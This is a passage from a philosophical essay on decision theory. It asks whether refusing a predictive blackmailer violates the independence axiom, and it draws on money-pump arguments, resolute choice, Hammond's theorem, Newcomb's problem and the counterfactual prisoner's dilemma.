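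Buchak's rule cannot justify the preference of Machina's mother either, because it never values a lottery above its best prize, and the mother values the coin toss above both of its results. Bradley and Stefánsson make this point about the equivalent case of two patients and one kidney. They represent both the mother's preferences and the Allais choices by adding counterfactuals to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which does not assume independence. They conclude that rationality does not require agents to maximise expected utility.

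### Fallenstein's defence of independence

A decade before Garrabrant's argument, Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, defended independence even for an agent who makes one choice among complete plans. She compares such a plan to a giant lookup table. Humans cannot survey all the available tables and pick one, as a perfectly rational agent could, so Fallenstein imagines a person instructing a perfectly rational genie. The person has to write a formula that will pick the best table from whatever set turns out to be available, so the formula must rank tables that the genie may never have to choose between.

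This is a good answer to Nesov. The agent may make only one decision, but if she doesn't know in advance which policies will be open to her, she needs preferences that cover the possibilities.

Fallenstein then argues that the ranking should satisfy independence. Suppose a powerful being called Omega is going to toss a fair coin and invites the agent to bet on it. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet earns $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has been called away, in which case it will cancel the game. The agent would bet on heads if she knew that Omega was still there, and wouldn't care how she had bet if she knew that it had gone. Since her bet has no influence on whether Omega has gone, she should bet on heads.

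Fallenstein compares this with a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave its probability unchanged, we should already consider the hypothesis more likely than we do. Similarly, if one piece of news would make a plan more attractive and the alternative would not make it less attractive, we should already find the plan more attractive than we do.

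Garrabrant can reject the comparison. Alice and Bob would choose Boston if California had never been possible, but he denies that they should prefer Boston on learning that the offer has failed. An updateless couple would still take into account what Bob stood to gain. Anyone who thinks a plan's attractiveness after some news can also depend on possibilities the news has ruled out will not find the rule about evidence persuasive.

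Fallenstein has another argument that does not depend on news. An outcome already includes everything the agent cares about, so she infers that the agent can prefer one plan to another only because of how likely each makes the various outcomes. She tests this on a case with the same structure as Machina's, in which a parent must decide which of two children gets an old car. Suppose the parent could either toss a coin or ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, and thinks the teacher is equally likely to name either child. A parent who would still rather toss the coin cares about more than the children's chances. How the parent decides must then be part of the outcome, and once it is included, the preference no longer violates independence.

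According to Fallenstein, anyone who wants to steer the world towards a probability distribution rather than an outcome has made a mistake. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) takes the opposite view, that an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects may themselves help to define her ends. If they do, we cannot prove her irrational by showing that she sometimes does badly when judged by outcomes alone. Fairness between two children is plausibly an end of this kind. The blackmail victim in our original table has no such end, because she only wants to keep her losses small.

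## Does refusing breach the independence axiom?

A parent who wants to be fair to two children may need a theory that allows her to violate independence. A blackmail victim needs such a theory only if refusing violates the axiom, which we can check by writing the victim's two policies as lotteries.

### The two policies as lotteries

- Policy of paying: a 0.99 chance of paying (−10), and otherwise no threat (0).
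- Policy of refusing: a 0.01 chance of exposure (−100), and otherwise no threat (0).

Before the blackmailer makes his forecast, the victim prefers the second lottery, which is worth −1 to her, to the first, which is worth −9.9. She also prefers a certain payment to certain exposure. Both preferences follow from a single utility function, the one in our original table, though they may seem to conflict. So they satisfy all the axioms, including independence, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

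Since the victim prefers paying to exposure, the independence axiom requires her to prefer a 0.99 chance of paying to a 0.99 chance of exposure, and a 0.01 chance of paying to a 0.01 chance of exposure, with no threat otherwise. She has both preferences. But she is choosing between a policy of paying, which gives her a 0.99 chance of having to pay, and a policy of refusing, which gives her a 0.01 chance of exposure. The axiom doesn't compare these directly, because the probabilities differ.

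The independence axiom lets us compare the policies of paying and refusing indirectly. Both include at least a 0.01 chance of no threat. Without that shared part, the policy of paying leaves a certain payment, and the policy of refusing leaves a 1/99 chance of exposure and otherwise no threat. By independence, the victim must rank the policies as she ranks these remainders. She considers paying exactly as bad as a 10 per cent risk of exposure, so she prefers a risk of about 1 per cent. Given her utilities, the axioms therefore require her to prefer the policy of refusing.

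*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) lists three ways to violate the version of independence we have been using. In each, the agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture of B with C to the matching mixture of A with C, is indifferent between the mixtures, or cannot rank them. The victim's preferences include none of these violations.

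She also respects a weaker principle that Gustafsson uses, which even some opponents of independence accept. Under this principle, one lottery is better than another if we can pair each of its outcomes with an equally probable, worse outcome of the other. Here refusing has the better outcome in the pair with probability 0.99 (no threat rather than paying), but paying has the better outcome in the pair with probability 0.01 (no threat rather than exposure), so neither policy dominates the other.

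### A preference that does violate the axiom

Suppose a woman would rather pay than suffer exposure, but prefers an even chance of exposure or no threat to an even chance of paying or no threat. Both mixtures have a probability of 0.5 and the same alternative, so this violates independence. No utility function u can fit her preferences. If u(paying) is higher than u(exposure), then

0.5 · u(paying) + 0.5 · u(no threat) > 0.5 · u(exposure) + 0.5 · u(no threat)

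The victim would have these preferences if she wanted to refuse a blackmailer whose forecasts were no better than coin tosses. But he would threaten half of the payers and half of the refusers, so refusing would prevent no threats and would replace some payments with exposures, and she would therefore pay him.

If a blackmailer forecasts correctly with probability q, the policy of paying gives a chance q of having to pay, and the policy of refusing gives a chance 1 − q of exposure. Suppose a critic knows only that a woman prefers paying to exposure and prefers the policy of refusing to the policy of paying. Some utility function fits both preferences if and only if q is greater than 0.5. At q = 0.8, for example, someone who loses 10 units of utility by paying and 30 by exposure expects to lose 8 under the policy of paying and 6 under the policy of refusing.

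The critic can say more if he knows the victim's utilities. Suppose she loses 10 by paying and 100 by being exposed, and the blackmailer's accuracy, q, is 0.8. A policy of paying is then as bad as an 8 per cent risk of exposure, while a policy of refusing carries a 20 per cent risk. If she preferred to refuse, she would violate the axioms taken together. With these losses, preferring to refuse can violate the axioms only when the blackmailer's accuracy is below the break-even point of 10/11.

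Gustafsson explains what is wrong with the coin-toss preference with a simple decision tree. Chance determines whether the woman receives a threat, and if she does, she chooses between paying and refusing. She prefers the plan of refusing before the toss, but prefers to pay once the threat has come. Whichever plan she follows, she acts against one of these preferences. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent doesn't follow a plan when she prefers the prospect of another available plan, and that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality. He concludes from these two principles that the woman's preferences are irrational.

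Our victim faces a similar conflict, although her preferences satisfy independence. Before the forecast she prefers the plan of refusing, and after the threat she prefers the result of paying. Gustafsson's two principles would therefore rule out her preferences, even though they satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. This problem doesn't arise in his own decision trees, because the probability of each chance branch is the same whatever the agent plans. He already considers limiting the principles to choices among finitely many options, since preferences that conform to expected utility theory could otherwise violate them too. A defender of refusal can ask for a further limit that excludes cases where somebody predicts the agent's plan. A critic can reply that the victim should pay once she has been threatened, but that is an objection to her act rather than to her preferences.

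### The argument from counterfactual mugging

A reader of Garrabrant's argument tried to derive a violation from counterfactual mugging. In this version, the agent pays $50 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she receives $1,000,000, provided that she would have paid on tails. Let P be paying, N not paying, and M the prize on heads. The argument has two premises:

- She prefers N to P, since she would rather keep $50 than lose it.
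- She prefers an even chance of P or M to an even chance of N or M, since payers expect to gain $499,975 and others expect nothing.

These preferences appear to have exactly the form that independence forbids. The reader noticed the flaw, however, which is that the value of M depends on the choice between P and N. In the payer's lottery "M" stands for $1,000,000, and in the other lottery it stands for nothing. The two mixtures therefore have no common component. If we fix the prize, the apparent violation disappears:

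| Prize on heads | Expectation if she pays on tails | Expectation if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 whatever she would do | $499,975 | $500,000 |
| Nothing whatever she would do | −$25 | $0 |
| $1,000,000 only if she would pay | $499,975 | $0 |

Independence applies to the first two rows, where the agent prefers not to pay, as the axiom requires. It does not apply to the third row, because paying on tails changes what she receives on heads.

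Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that outcomes have to specify everything the agent cares about. M therefore can't be the single outcome "whatever my policy has earned me", because that description leaves out how much money she gets. A commenter on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* made the point more generally and told people whose possible futures interact that "you're just not representing them correctly". He also thought that the agent should keep her money in counterfactual mugging, because the game is over. One can therefore accept this diagnosis without accepting that she should pay.

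### When the best policy is the best act after each observation

In ordinary life it makes no difference whether an expected utility maximiser compares policies in advance or acts as the occasion arises. To see why, suppose an agent might make any of the observations x₁ to xₖ, and a policy tells her to respond with the acts a₁ to aₖ. Its expected utility is

EU(policy) = P(x₁ | policy) · V(x₁, policy) + … + P(xₖ | policy) · V(xₖ, policy)

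Here P(x | policy) is the chance that she observes x if she has that policy, and V(x, policy) is the expected utility of what follows. Now assume two conditions:

- The chance of each observation is the same whatever her policy.
- What follows an observation depends on what she does then, and not on what she would have done after a different observation.

The formula then simplifies to

EU(policy) = P(x₁) · V(x₁, a₁) + … + P(xₖ) · V(xₖ, aₖ)

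Each act now appears in only one term, so she can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Since P(x₁) is fixed, the best a₁ is the act with the highest V(x₁, a₁), which is the act she would choose after observing x₁ and updating on it. The same holds for every other observation with nonzero probability, so the best policy consists of the best act after each such observation.

The first condition can be weakened slightly to require only that the chance of each observation doesn't depend on how she would respond to the *others*. The chances have to add up to 1, so if her response to a threat changed the chance of a threat, it would also change the chance of observing something else.

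Statisticians rely on this result when they choose a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from data. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, proves that if a rule minimises the expected loss after each possible observation, it is also optimal by the prior. MIT's *Bayes Procedures* gives the example of a loss equal to the square of the error, where the best estimate is the average value of the quantity given the data. In both, the choice of rule does not affect the probability of the data, and the proof would not apply if it did.

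A prediction of the agent's behavior can break either condition. Blackmail breaks the first, because the chance of a threat depends on how the victim would respond to one. Counterfactual mugging satisfies the first, because the coin is fair whatever the agent's policy, but it breaks the second, because the prize on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

The proof also relies on independence. Dai wrote in his post that this axiom allows us to compute the utility of a choice in one state without considering its consequences in other states. Garrabrant's couple, who move to Atlanta only because they might have gone to California, can satisfy both conditions and still find that their best policy differs from the best act after they hear the news. The best policy can therefore differ from the best act either because the agent violates independence or because her conduct affects the branches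 she isn't on, and the refuser needs only the second reason.

*On The Independence Axiom* conflates updating on an observation with the evaluation that the axiom requires, treating them as formally the same. A commenter objected that UDT violates only "common sense independence", which seems right for blackmail. We expect what happens on one branch to be irrelevant to a choice on another, and usually it is, but the axiom only constrains preferences among lotteries.

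### Newcomb's problem and simulated victims

The derivation assumes that the agent uses the same kind of probability to evaluate both policies and acts. In Newcomb's problem, there is only one observation the agent could make before choosing, so a policy is just an act. Yet CDT recommends taking both boxes, while the best policy by evidential probabilities is to take one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that if the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, the evidential expected value is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both, though CDT still favours taking both.

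The gap closes when the predictor is inaccurate enough. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports simulations in which software agents faced predictors of varying accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.5, the prediction was independent of the agent's policy, and taking both boxes was best. With the prizes used, taking one box was best at accuracies above 0.55. The agents had full information about the rewards and consistently chose the best policy.

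Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent could also agree with the best policy when the predictor is accurate. She might if she thought she could be a simulation run by the predictor, because a simulated agent's choice causes the forecast. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the closed box at random. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. This makes him 75 per cent accurate. If the agent divides her confidence in proportion to the expected number of agents in her position, she assigns a probability of 1/3 to being a simulation. Taking one box then has a 1/3 chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 2/3 chance of costing $1,000, so CDT recommends it.

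We can build our blackmailer in the same way. Suppose 98 per cent of the time he simulates the victim receiving a threat, and threatens the real victim only if the simulated one pays. The other 2 per cent of the time, he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to make the threat. He then threatens payers with probability 0.99 and refusers with probability 0.01, as before. We also assume the simulated victim cares what happens to the real one.

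A victim who receives a threat and expects to refuse it will be about 99 per cent confident that she is a simulation, since real refusers seldom receive threats. If she refuses, she expects to lose about 1. If she pays, she probably causes the blackmailer to threaten the real victim, who will refuse and lose 100. She therefore expects to lose about 99 by paying, so under CDT she should refuse. But a victim who expects to pay is only about 50 per cent confident that she is a simulation. She expects to lose about 50 by refusing and 10 by paying, so under CDT she should pay.

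CDT can therefore support either policy here, depending on what the victim expects of herself. This fits Cooper and colleagues' proof that, under certain conditions, CDT can recommend the best policy, though it may also be able to recommend others. They also show that the method can fail if a slight change in the agent's probability of choosing an act makes the forecast jump. The method does not apply to someone like Schwarz, who is sure that he is real.

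### Verdicts on the three charges

Even if the victim's preferences satisfy independence, she may be wrong to refuse. Schwarz distinguishes the axioms about lotteries from the rule that one should choose by expected utility. He suspects that an agent whose utility is proportional to money could satisfy the axioms while ranking lotteries in a way that breaks the rule.

Whether any utility function fits her behaviour depends on what we count as a choice. Suppose she pays an unresponsive blackmailer 10 to avoid exposure, and later refuses a responsive one who makes the same demand. If we record each act as a choice between two certain outcomes, she has chosen paying over exposure and then exposure over paying, and no utility function over the three outcomes fits both. The utilities in our table do fit both choices if we instead record the policies she follows.

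| Charge | Verdict | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing has lower expected utility than paying | True by the probabilities she has after the threat (−100 against −10), false by those she had before it (−1 against −9.9) | The second comparison lets the forecast vary with her policy |
| Her preferences violate independence | False | She loses 10 by paying and 100 by exposure, these figures cover everything she cares about, and the blackmailer threatens 99 per cent of payers and 1 per cent of refusers |
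| No utility function fits her behaviour | False if we record policies, true if we record single acts | Utilities attach only to the three outcomes, and she pays unresponsive blackmailers |

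## Do agents who depart from the axiom expose themselves to sure losses?

The blackmail victim can refuse without violating independence. Garrabrant's couple and the people who make the usual Allais choices do violate it, and the standard argument against them is that someone who knows their preferences can take money from them at no risk. This argument bears on the victim too, because it relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible when the agent makes it, and critics use the same principle against refusal.

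### Hammond's theorem

Decision theorists call this principle consequentialism, though it has nothing to do with the ethical doctrine. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines it as judging an act only by the consequences it might have. A second principle, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to carry out, at each later choice, the plan she judged best at the start. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the economist Peter Hammond (1988) proved that the two principles together imply the independence axiom.

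To see why, suppose an agent prefers A to B. A chance event gives her C with probability 1 − p, and otherwise lets her choose between A and B. If she does not get C, consequentialism requires her to choose as if C had never been possible, so she takes A. Before the chance event, she could plan to take A, which gives her A with probability p and otherwise C, or plan to take B, which gives her B with probability p and otherwise C. If she preferred the plan to take B, dynamic consistency would require her to follow it. She could not then obey both principles, so an agent who prefers A to B and obeys both never prefers the plan to take B.

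She cannot be indifferent between the two mixtures either. Hammond's decision rules list the acceptable options at each choice, and there may be several. If she were indifferent, both plans would be acceptable at the start, so taking B would have to be acceptable later. But she prefers A to B, so consequentialism makes A the only acceptable option at that point. She must therefore prefer the mixture that contains A, as the axiom requires.

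*Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, an online summary of the paper, divides the assumptions differently. A language model wrote the summary, and Hammond called it very good. In it, consequentialism means that if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, the agent's choices must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever the trees' shape. Consistency means that the agent must make the same choices in the rest of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem. The proof works with either division. Hammond also assumes that the agent's rule covers every finite tree that can be built from the given consequences. Under these assumptions, the agent must maximise expected utility if small changes in the odds never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable.

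The probabilities of chance events in these trees don't depend on the agent's plans, so the theorem does not cover our blackmailer. The refuser gives up consequentialism without violating independence. But an agent who violates independence must give up one of the two principles, and whether she loses money depends on which one she gives up.

### A money pump for the Allais chooser

Suppose a woman follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. She receives $1 million with probability 0.89. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

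If she gets to choose, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her and the million is worth 1, so she gambles. Beforehand, however, she prefers the plan to take the million. That plan guarantees her $1 million, which is worth 1. The plan to gamble gives her a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing, and is worth 0.9901.

A dealer could charge her twice if she didn't look ahead. Suppose she starts with the plan to gamble. She pays a small fee to switch to the million, and if the choice comes up, she pays another to switch back. But an agent with foresight won't pay for a switch that she expects to reverse.

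If she foresees her later choice, she is exposed to a different offer. Before the chance event, the dealer offers to bind her to taking the million. She expects to gamble otherwise, so this is worth up to 1 − 0.9901 = 0.0099 to her, or $9,900 if her utility is proportional to money up to $1 million. Suppose the dealer charges $5,000. She accepts and ends up with $995,000 for certain. She could have had $1 million for certain by turning down the gamble when the time came.

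This is a money pump by the definition in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would pay nothing, because she would prefer gambling both before the chance event (1.09 against 1) and after it (1.82 against 1).

The woman would also pay not to learn, before choosing, whether she had already won the million. Without that information she would choose the million, but if she learned first, she would gamble, which she now considers worse. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that every violation of independence leads to situations in which the agent avoids information.

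So far the dealer has relied on her preferring the gamble to the million once she has to choose. Not everyone who makes the Allais choices need have that preference, so *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes a pump that uses only the Allais choices themselves. A fair coin decides which lottery the woman holds, and the dealer offers her a swap for a small fee:

| | She holds | The dealer offers |
|---|---|---|
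| Heads | 0.11 chance of $1 million | 0.10 chance of $5 million |
| Tails | 0.89 chance of $1 million, 0.10 chance of $5 million | $1 million for certain |

She accepts either offer, because she has the usual Allais preferences. But viewed from before the toss, the two swaps leave her overall chances unchanged, at 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing, so their only effect is that she pays the fees. If the dealer offers before the toss to leave her alone for a smaller fee, she will pay it, although she could have avoided every fee by refusing the swaps.

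### Resolute choice

The woman in the first example used sophisticated choice, meaning she predicted her later choice and planned around it. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) recommends resolute choice instead. A resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole decision tree and then follows it. If the woman were resolute, she would plan to take the million and then take it, so the dealer would have nothing to sell her. She would keep dynamic consistency but give up consequentialism.

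Mark Machina defended a related position in 1989, that an agent may take into account the parts of the tree she can no longer reach. On this view, the woman still evaluates the whole arrangement after missing the 0.89 chance. Taking the million is still worth 1 to her and gambling 0.9901, so she prefers the million and is not tempted to gamble. The mother in Machina's example reasons the same way when she declines to toss the coin again.

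Ihor Kendiukhov's 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* uses these ideas to argue for dropping the axiom. He compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from the other postulates before finding that geometry could do without it. He reads Hammond's theorem as showing that independence is one way, but not the only way, to avoid exploitation. He argues that an agent protects herself by following through on her plans, which a resolute agent does whether or not she satisfies the axiom.

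Kendiukhov originally wrote that sophisticated choosers are also safe, because they never form a plan they will later abandon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that this is false on the usual definition of a money pump. The Allais chooser who pays $5,000 to bind herself carries out her plan exactly, and nobody talks her into a series of trades, but she still pays for something she could have had for free. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

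Thornley also questioned Kendiukhov's claim that independence must be too strong because so many theories of choice relax it. Two of those theories, John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, describe how people actually choose, so they are weak evidence about how people ought to choose, although Buchak defends a rank-dependent theory as a norm. Thornley's most serious complaint was that the essay had not answered Gustafsson's arguments against resolute choice.

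### Gustafsson's objections

Gustafsson's main question about resolute choice is what the agent prefers when the time comes to carry out her plan. If the Allais chooser still prefers the gamble but takes the million, she acts against her own preferences. He considers this irrational, because those preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about. Gauthier had defended such acts by arguing that the agent does better by following her plan than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson replies that her only options now are to follow the plan or depart from it, and she prefers to depart.

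If adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she now wants the million, she is safe from the dealer. But then, he writes, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because she escaped only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. He adds that changing one's preferences is a further option, which needs its own branch in the decision tree. If its drawbacks are large enough, she won't take it, and she still faces the original problem.

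Schwarz makes the same point about an agent whose plan removes her ability to depart from it. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast was a different option from sailing past them free. A person who merely makes a plan can usually still break it. Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent needs a capacity to bind herself, though she would then be the automaton he describes.

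The agent might instead care about keeping to her plans. McClennen at one stage suggested a second-order preference for steadfastness, but Gustafsson objects that any such concern already belongs among her ordinary preferences. Including it there makes "$1 million, as planned" and "$1 million" different outcomes, but he thinks it irrational to care about this difference for its own sake, since merely having decided on a plan gives her no reason to follow it. He also rejects appealing to a wish not to be exploited, because an opportunity that has passed is a sunk cost. He accepts that Machina's mother has reasonable preferences, but only because fairness to the children can be part of the outcome.

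An agent who is resolute in a weaker sense keeps to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. She never has to act against her preferences, but this kind of resoluteness doesn't help the Allais chooser, who does prefer to depart.

### Replies to Gustafsson

Kendiukhov answers with an example from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. This theory evaluates a bet by how fast a person's wealth would grow over time if she kept taking similar bets. Suppose she has $100, and each bet has an even chance of adding 60 per cent to her wealth or halving it. A win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 0.8, so the theory recommends declining. If each bet instead adds $60 or subtracts $50 regardless of her wealth, she gains $5 per bet on average, and the theory recommends accepting.

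According to Kendiukhov, such an agent violates independence because her attitude to a bet depends on what surrounds it. But at every point she wants the fastest growth over her whole path, so she can follow her plan without acting against her preferences or changing them to suit it.

Commenters disputed whether this agent violates independence. One argued that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth makes nearly the same choices and satisfies the axiom. Kendiukhov replied that the two agents choose differently when gains are added, and they do for the second bet above, which a logarithmic agent with $100 would decline. The commenter answered that they differ only when bets are large compared with the agent's wealth, and that an agent who ignores risk in those cases may be ruined, which is bad for growth.

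Another commenter noted that agents who satisfy independence also keep to their plans. To support resolute choice, Kendiukhov would need a case in which the growth-seeking agent keeps to its plan even though it would depart from it if it evaluated its options afresh. The Allais chooser faces that conflict, but Kendiukhov doesn't show that the growth-seeking agent does, so his example doesn't answer Gustafsson's objection.

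She has a better reply in Machina's position or in Garrabrant's updatelessness. If she evaluates whole policies throughout, she prefers the million both before and after the chance event, and she doesn't have to give up any of her preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* rules this out with a premise called Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rational status of an option depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. This premise restates consequentialism, so the pumps cannot persuade someone who rejects it. Persuading her would depend on Gustafsson's separate claim that reasons from closed branches no longer count.

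This claim is plausible for the Allais chooser. The mother can explain that the boy's lost chance still matters because it made her treatment of him fair. It is harder to explain why a million dollars that the gambler has already failed to win should make her more cautious now. Kendiukhov writes that a large safety net elsewhere in a lottery lets a person take more risk, but a commenter pointed out that people who make the usual Allais choices do the reverse, playing safe when the rest of the lottery pays a million and taking the risk when it pays nothing.

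The same commenter objected more generally that an agent who gives up consequentialism will sometimes choose an option that satisfies her preferences less well than another available at that moment. Money pumps are bad for a similar reason, so it seems odd to avoid them by accepting this other kind of loss. But this is a loss only relative to the options still available at the moment of choice, and the resolute Allais chooser loses nothing over the whole tree.

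### What the pumps assume

Thornley has also argued that people who appeal to money pumps often treat them as if they were theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. An argument from exploitation to the axioms needs premises about how agents choose, and these can be false.

Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose a woman cannot rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and an extra $100 in either wouldn't settle it. She might trade the Paris job for the Rome job, and then trade that for the Paris job with $100 less. But her preferences don't require her to make either trade. She can avoid the loss by never accepting anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy never requires her to act against a preference, if her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead.

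Gustafsson's argument for the full independence axiom assumes completeness, so doubts about completeness affect it. Those doubts don't protect the Allais chooser from the coin-toss pump, which does not assume that her preferences are complete. The pump does assume that she looks ahead and respects the principle about paired outcomes that we applied to the victim's two policies. Buchak accepts a stronger version of that principle.

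For continuity, Gustafsson himself finds only something close to a money pump. A victim who would pay a fixed fee to remove even the tiniest risk of exposure still gets a very small benefit for her money, so he has to add a principle against paying for such reductions. He thinks the argument is compelling only if it is irrational for her to consider one outcome infinitely worse than another.

Schwarz argues that a money pump requires the same outcome to appear at several points in a decision tree, which may be impossible if an agent can care about anything. Her outcomes may then include how she came to choose. For example, "$1 million after turning down a gamble" cannot appear in a tree that contains no gamble. Hammond's theorem has the same problem. It requires the consequences to include everything that matters to the agent, such as regret and sunk costs, but it also requires a decision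 rule for every tree one could build from those consequences, even trees in which they could not occur.

Schwarz suggests repairing the argument by considering someone who cares only about money, for whom these trees make sense, and showing that she would incur avoidable losses unless she maximised expected utility. If one general rule of choice applies to everybody, it can't be a rule that fails for her. People already argue this way about Newcomb's problem. The result still covers only choices between monetary lotteries, and Schwarz extends it on the grounds that maximising expected utility is the simplest rule that fits those choices. Our blackmail victim is nearly as simple as his agent, since she cares about only three outcomes.

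### Paying to be bound against blackmail

We now apply the test to a victim who follows CDT and so maximises expected utility act by act. As we saw, she would pay up to 8.9 to bind herself before the blackmailer makes his forecast.

A lawyer offers to bind her to refusing if she pays a fee of 5, and she accepts. She then loses 5 if no threat comes and 105 if one does. If she had been someone who refuses without being bound, she would have lost 0 or 100, with the same probabilities. Whatever happens, she is 5 worse off than under a plan that costs nothing to adopt.

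| | Allais chooser | Victim who follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Better plan at the start | Take the million (1 against 0.9901) | Refuse (−1 against −9.9) |
| Preference when she has to choose | Gamble (1.65 against 1) | Pay (−10 against −100) |
| Most she would pay to bind herself | 0.0099 | 8.9 |
| Violates independence | Yes | No |

A defender of CDT may excuse the victim by saying that she could not really have refused for free, because she would not have refused when the time came. But the Allais chooser can say the same about the sure million, and would then be excused too.

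The Allais chooser would avoid her sure loss if her preferences satisfied independence, so the loss could count against those preferences. But the blackmail victim's preferences among lotteries already satisfy every axiom, so her loss can only count against the rule she uses to choose acts based on her preferences. Without the lawyer, she faces no sure loss, because neither policy is better in every case.

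### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In another case, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks her for $100. He then gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who ignores the branches she is not on does worse however the coin lands. Two people independently devised the case as a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging.

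| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. The agent's prize depends on what she would have done on tails, so under CDT she keeps her $100. She would reason the same way on tails, so she gains nothing, whereas someone who always pays gains $9,900. In counterfactual mugging, refusing after losing the toss at least leaves a person richer in the world she is in. Here, the policy of never paying has no such advantage, and attitudes to risk make no difference, because always paying is better whichever way the coin lands.

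EDT may do better than CDT here. An EDT agent who treats paying on heads as evidence that she would also have paid on tails will pay, since paying then has the higher expectation, but she refuses if she considers the two responses unrelated. An updateless agent pays without settling whether they are related, because she is choosing what to do on both heads and tails.

A 2026 refinement prompted by Kendiukhov's essay replaces the prize with a penalty. The predictor asks for $1, and he does $1 million in damage if he predicts that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays loses $1, and someone who never pays loses $1 million.

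One reader objected that the change turns a bribe into extortion, and that a theory that recommends accepting bribes and resisting extortion might treat the two versions differently. But as the case is stated, the predictor asks everyone for the dollar, whatever he expects them to do. He is therefore like an unresponsive blackmailer, and an FDT agent pays such blackmailers.

### Does it matter that a predictor is involved?

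Strictly by Gustafsson's definition, the original counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is not a money pump, because the agent pays nothing and only misses a gain. Gustafsson does not consider that enough to show that she is irrational. He describes a case in which someone offers an endless series of ever larger payments but takes everything back, with a penalty, from anyone who accepts them all. Whenever the agent stops, she could have had more by stopping later, so even someone with perfectly rational preferences must miss a sure gain.

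The 2026 version is closer to a money pump, because the agent is certain to lose $1 million and could have avoided this for $1. It becomes a money pump if she hears the rules in advance and somebody offers to bind her to paying. A CDT agent would give almost $1 million to be bound, although she could follow the same policy for free.

Gustafsson also requires that an exploiter not rely on knowledge that the agent lacks. The predictor can meet this requirement, because the agent can know, as he does, how she would respond to each result of the toss.

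A more important difference is that the prizes and probabilities in Gustafsson's trees are the same whoever is choosing. If two people face the same offers and only one of them loses money, her preferences are at fault. A predictor offers different prospects to different people, so a critic can say that the agent loses because of how the predictor treats people like her.

Schwarz presses this point with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, but those who would take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, while those who would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this case less fair than the original.

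A commenter answered that predictors of the first kind are common, since people constantly decide whether to trust one another, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that cases of trust may not favour FDT, because real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other.

With infallible predictors, someone who faced both problems would get $1,001,000 in total by taking one box in Newcomb's problem and $1,002,000 by taking both boxes. An updateless agent who considered the two problems equally likely would therefore take both boxes in each. For any fixed response to Newcomb's problem, there could be a predictor who penalises it, whereas an expected utility maximiser is safe from every money pump in ordinary finite decision trees. A sure loss to a predictor is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss to a dealer. But an agent who chooses her policy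 with the likely predictors in mind never adopts one that another available policy would beat in every case. An agent who follows CDT has no such guarantee, even if she knew all the rules of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma before the toss.

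## When is a policy of refusing the best one?

Whether refusing is best depends on which blackmailers the victim is likely to meet and whose results we compare. Suppose a thousand people would pay our blackmailer and another thousand would refuse him.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number he threatens | 990 | 10 |
| Average loss among those he threatens | 10 | 100 |
| Average loss in the whole group | 9.9 | 1 |

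Payers do better among the people he threatens, and refusers do better overall.

### Whose results count

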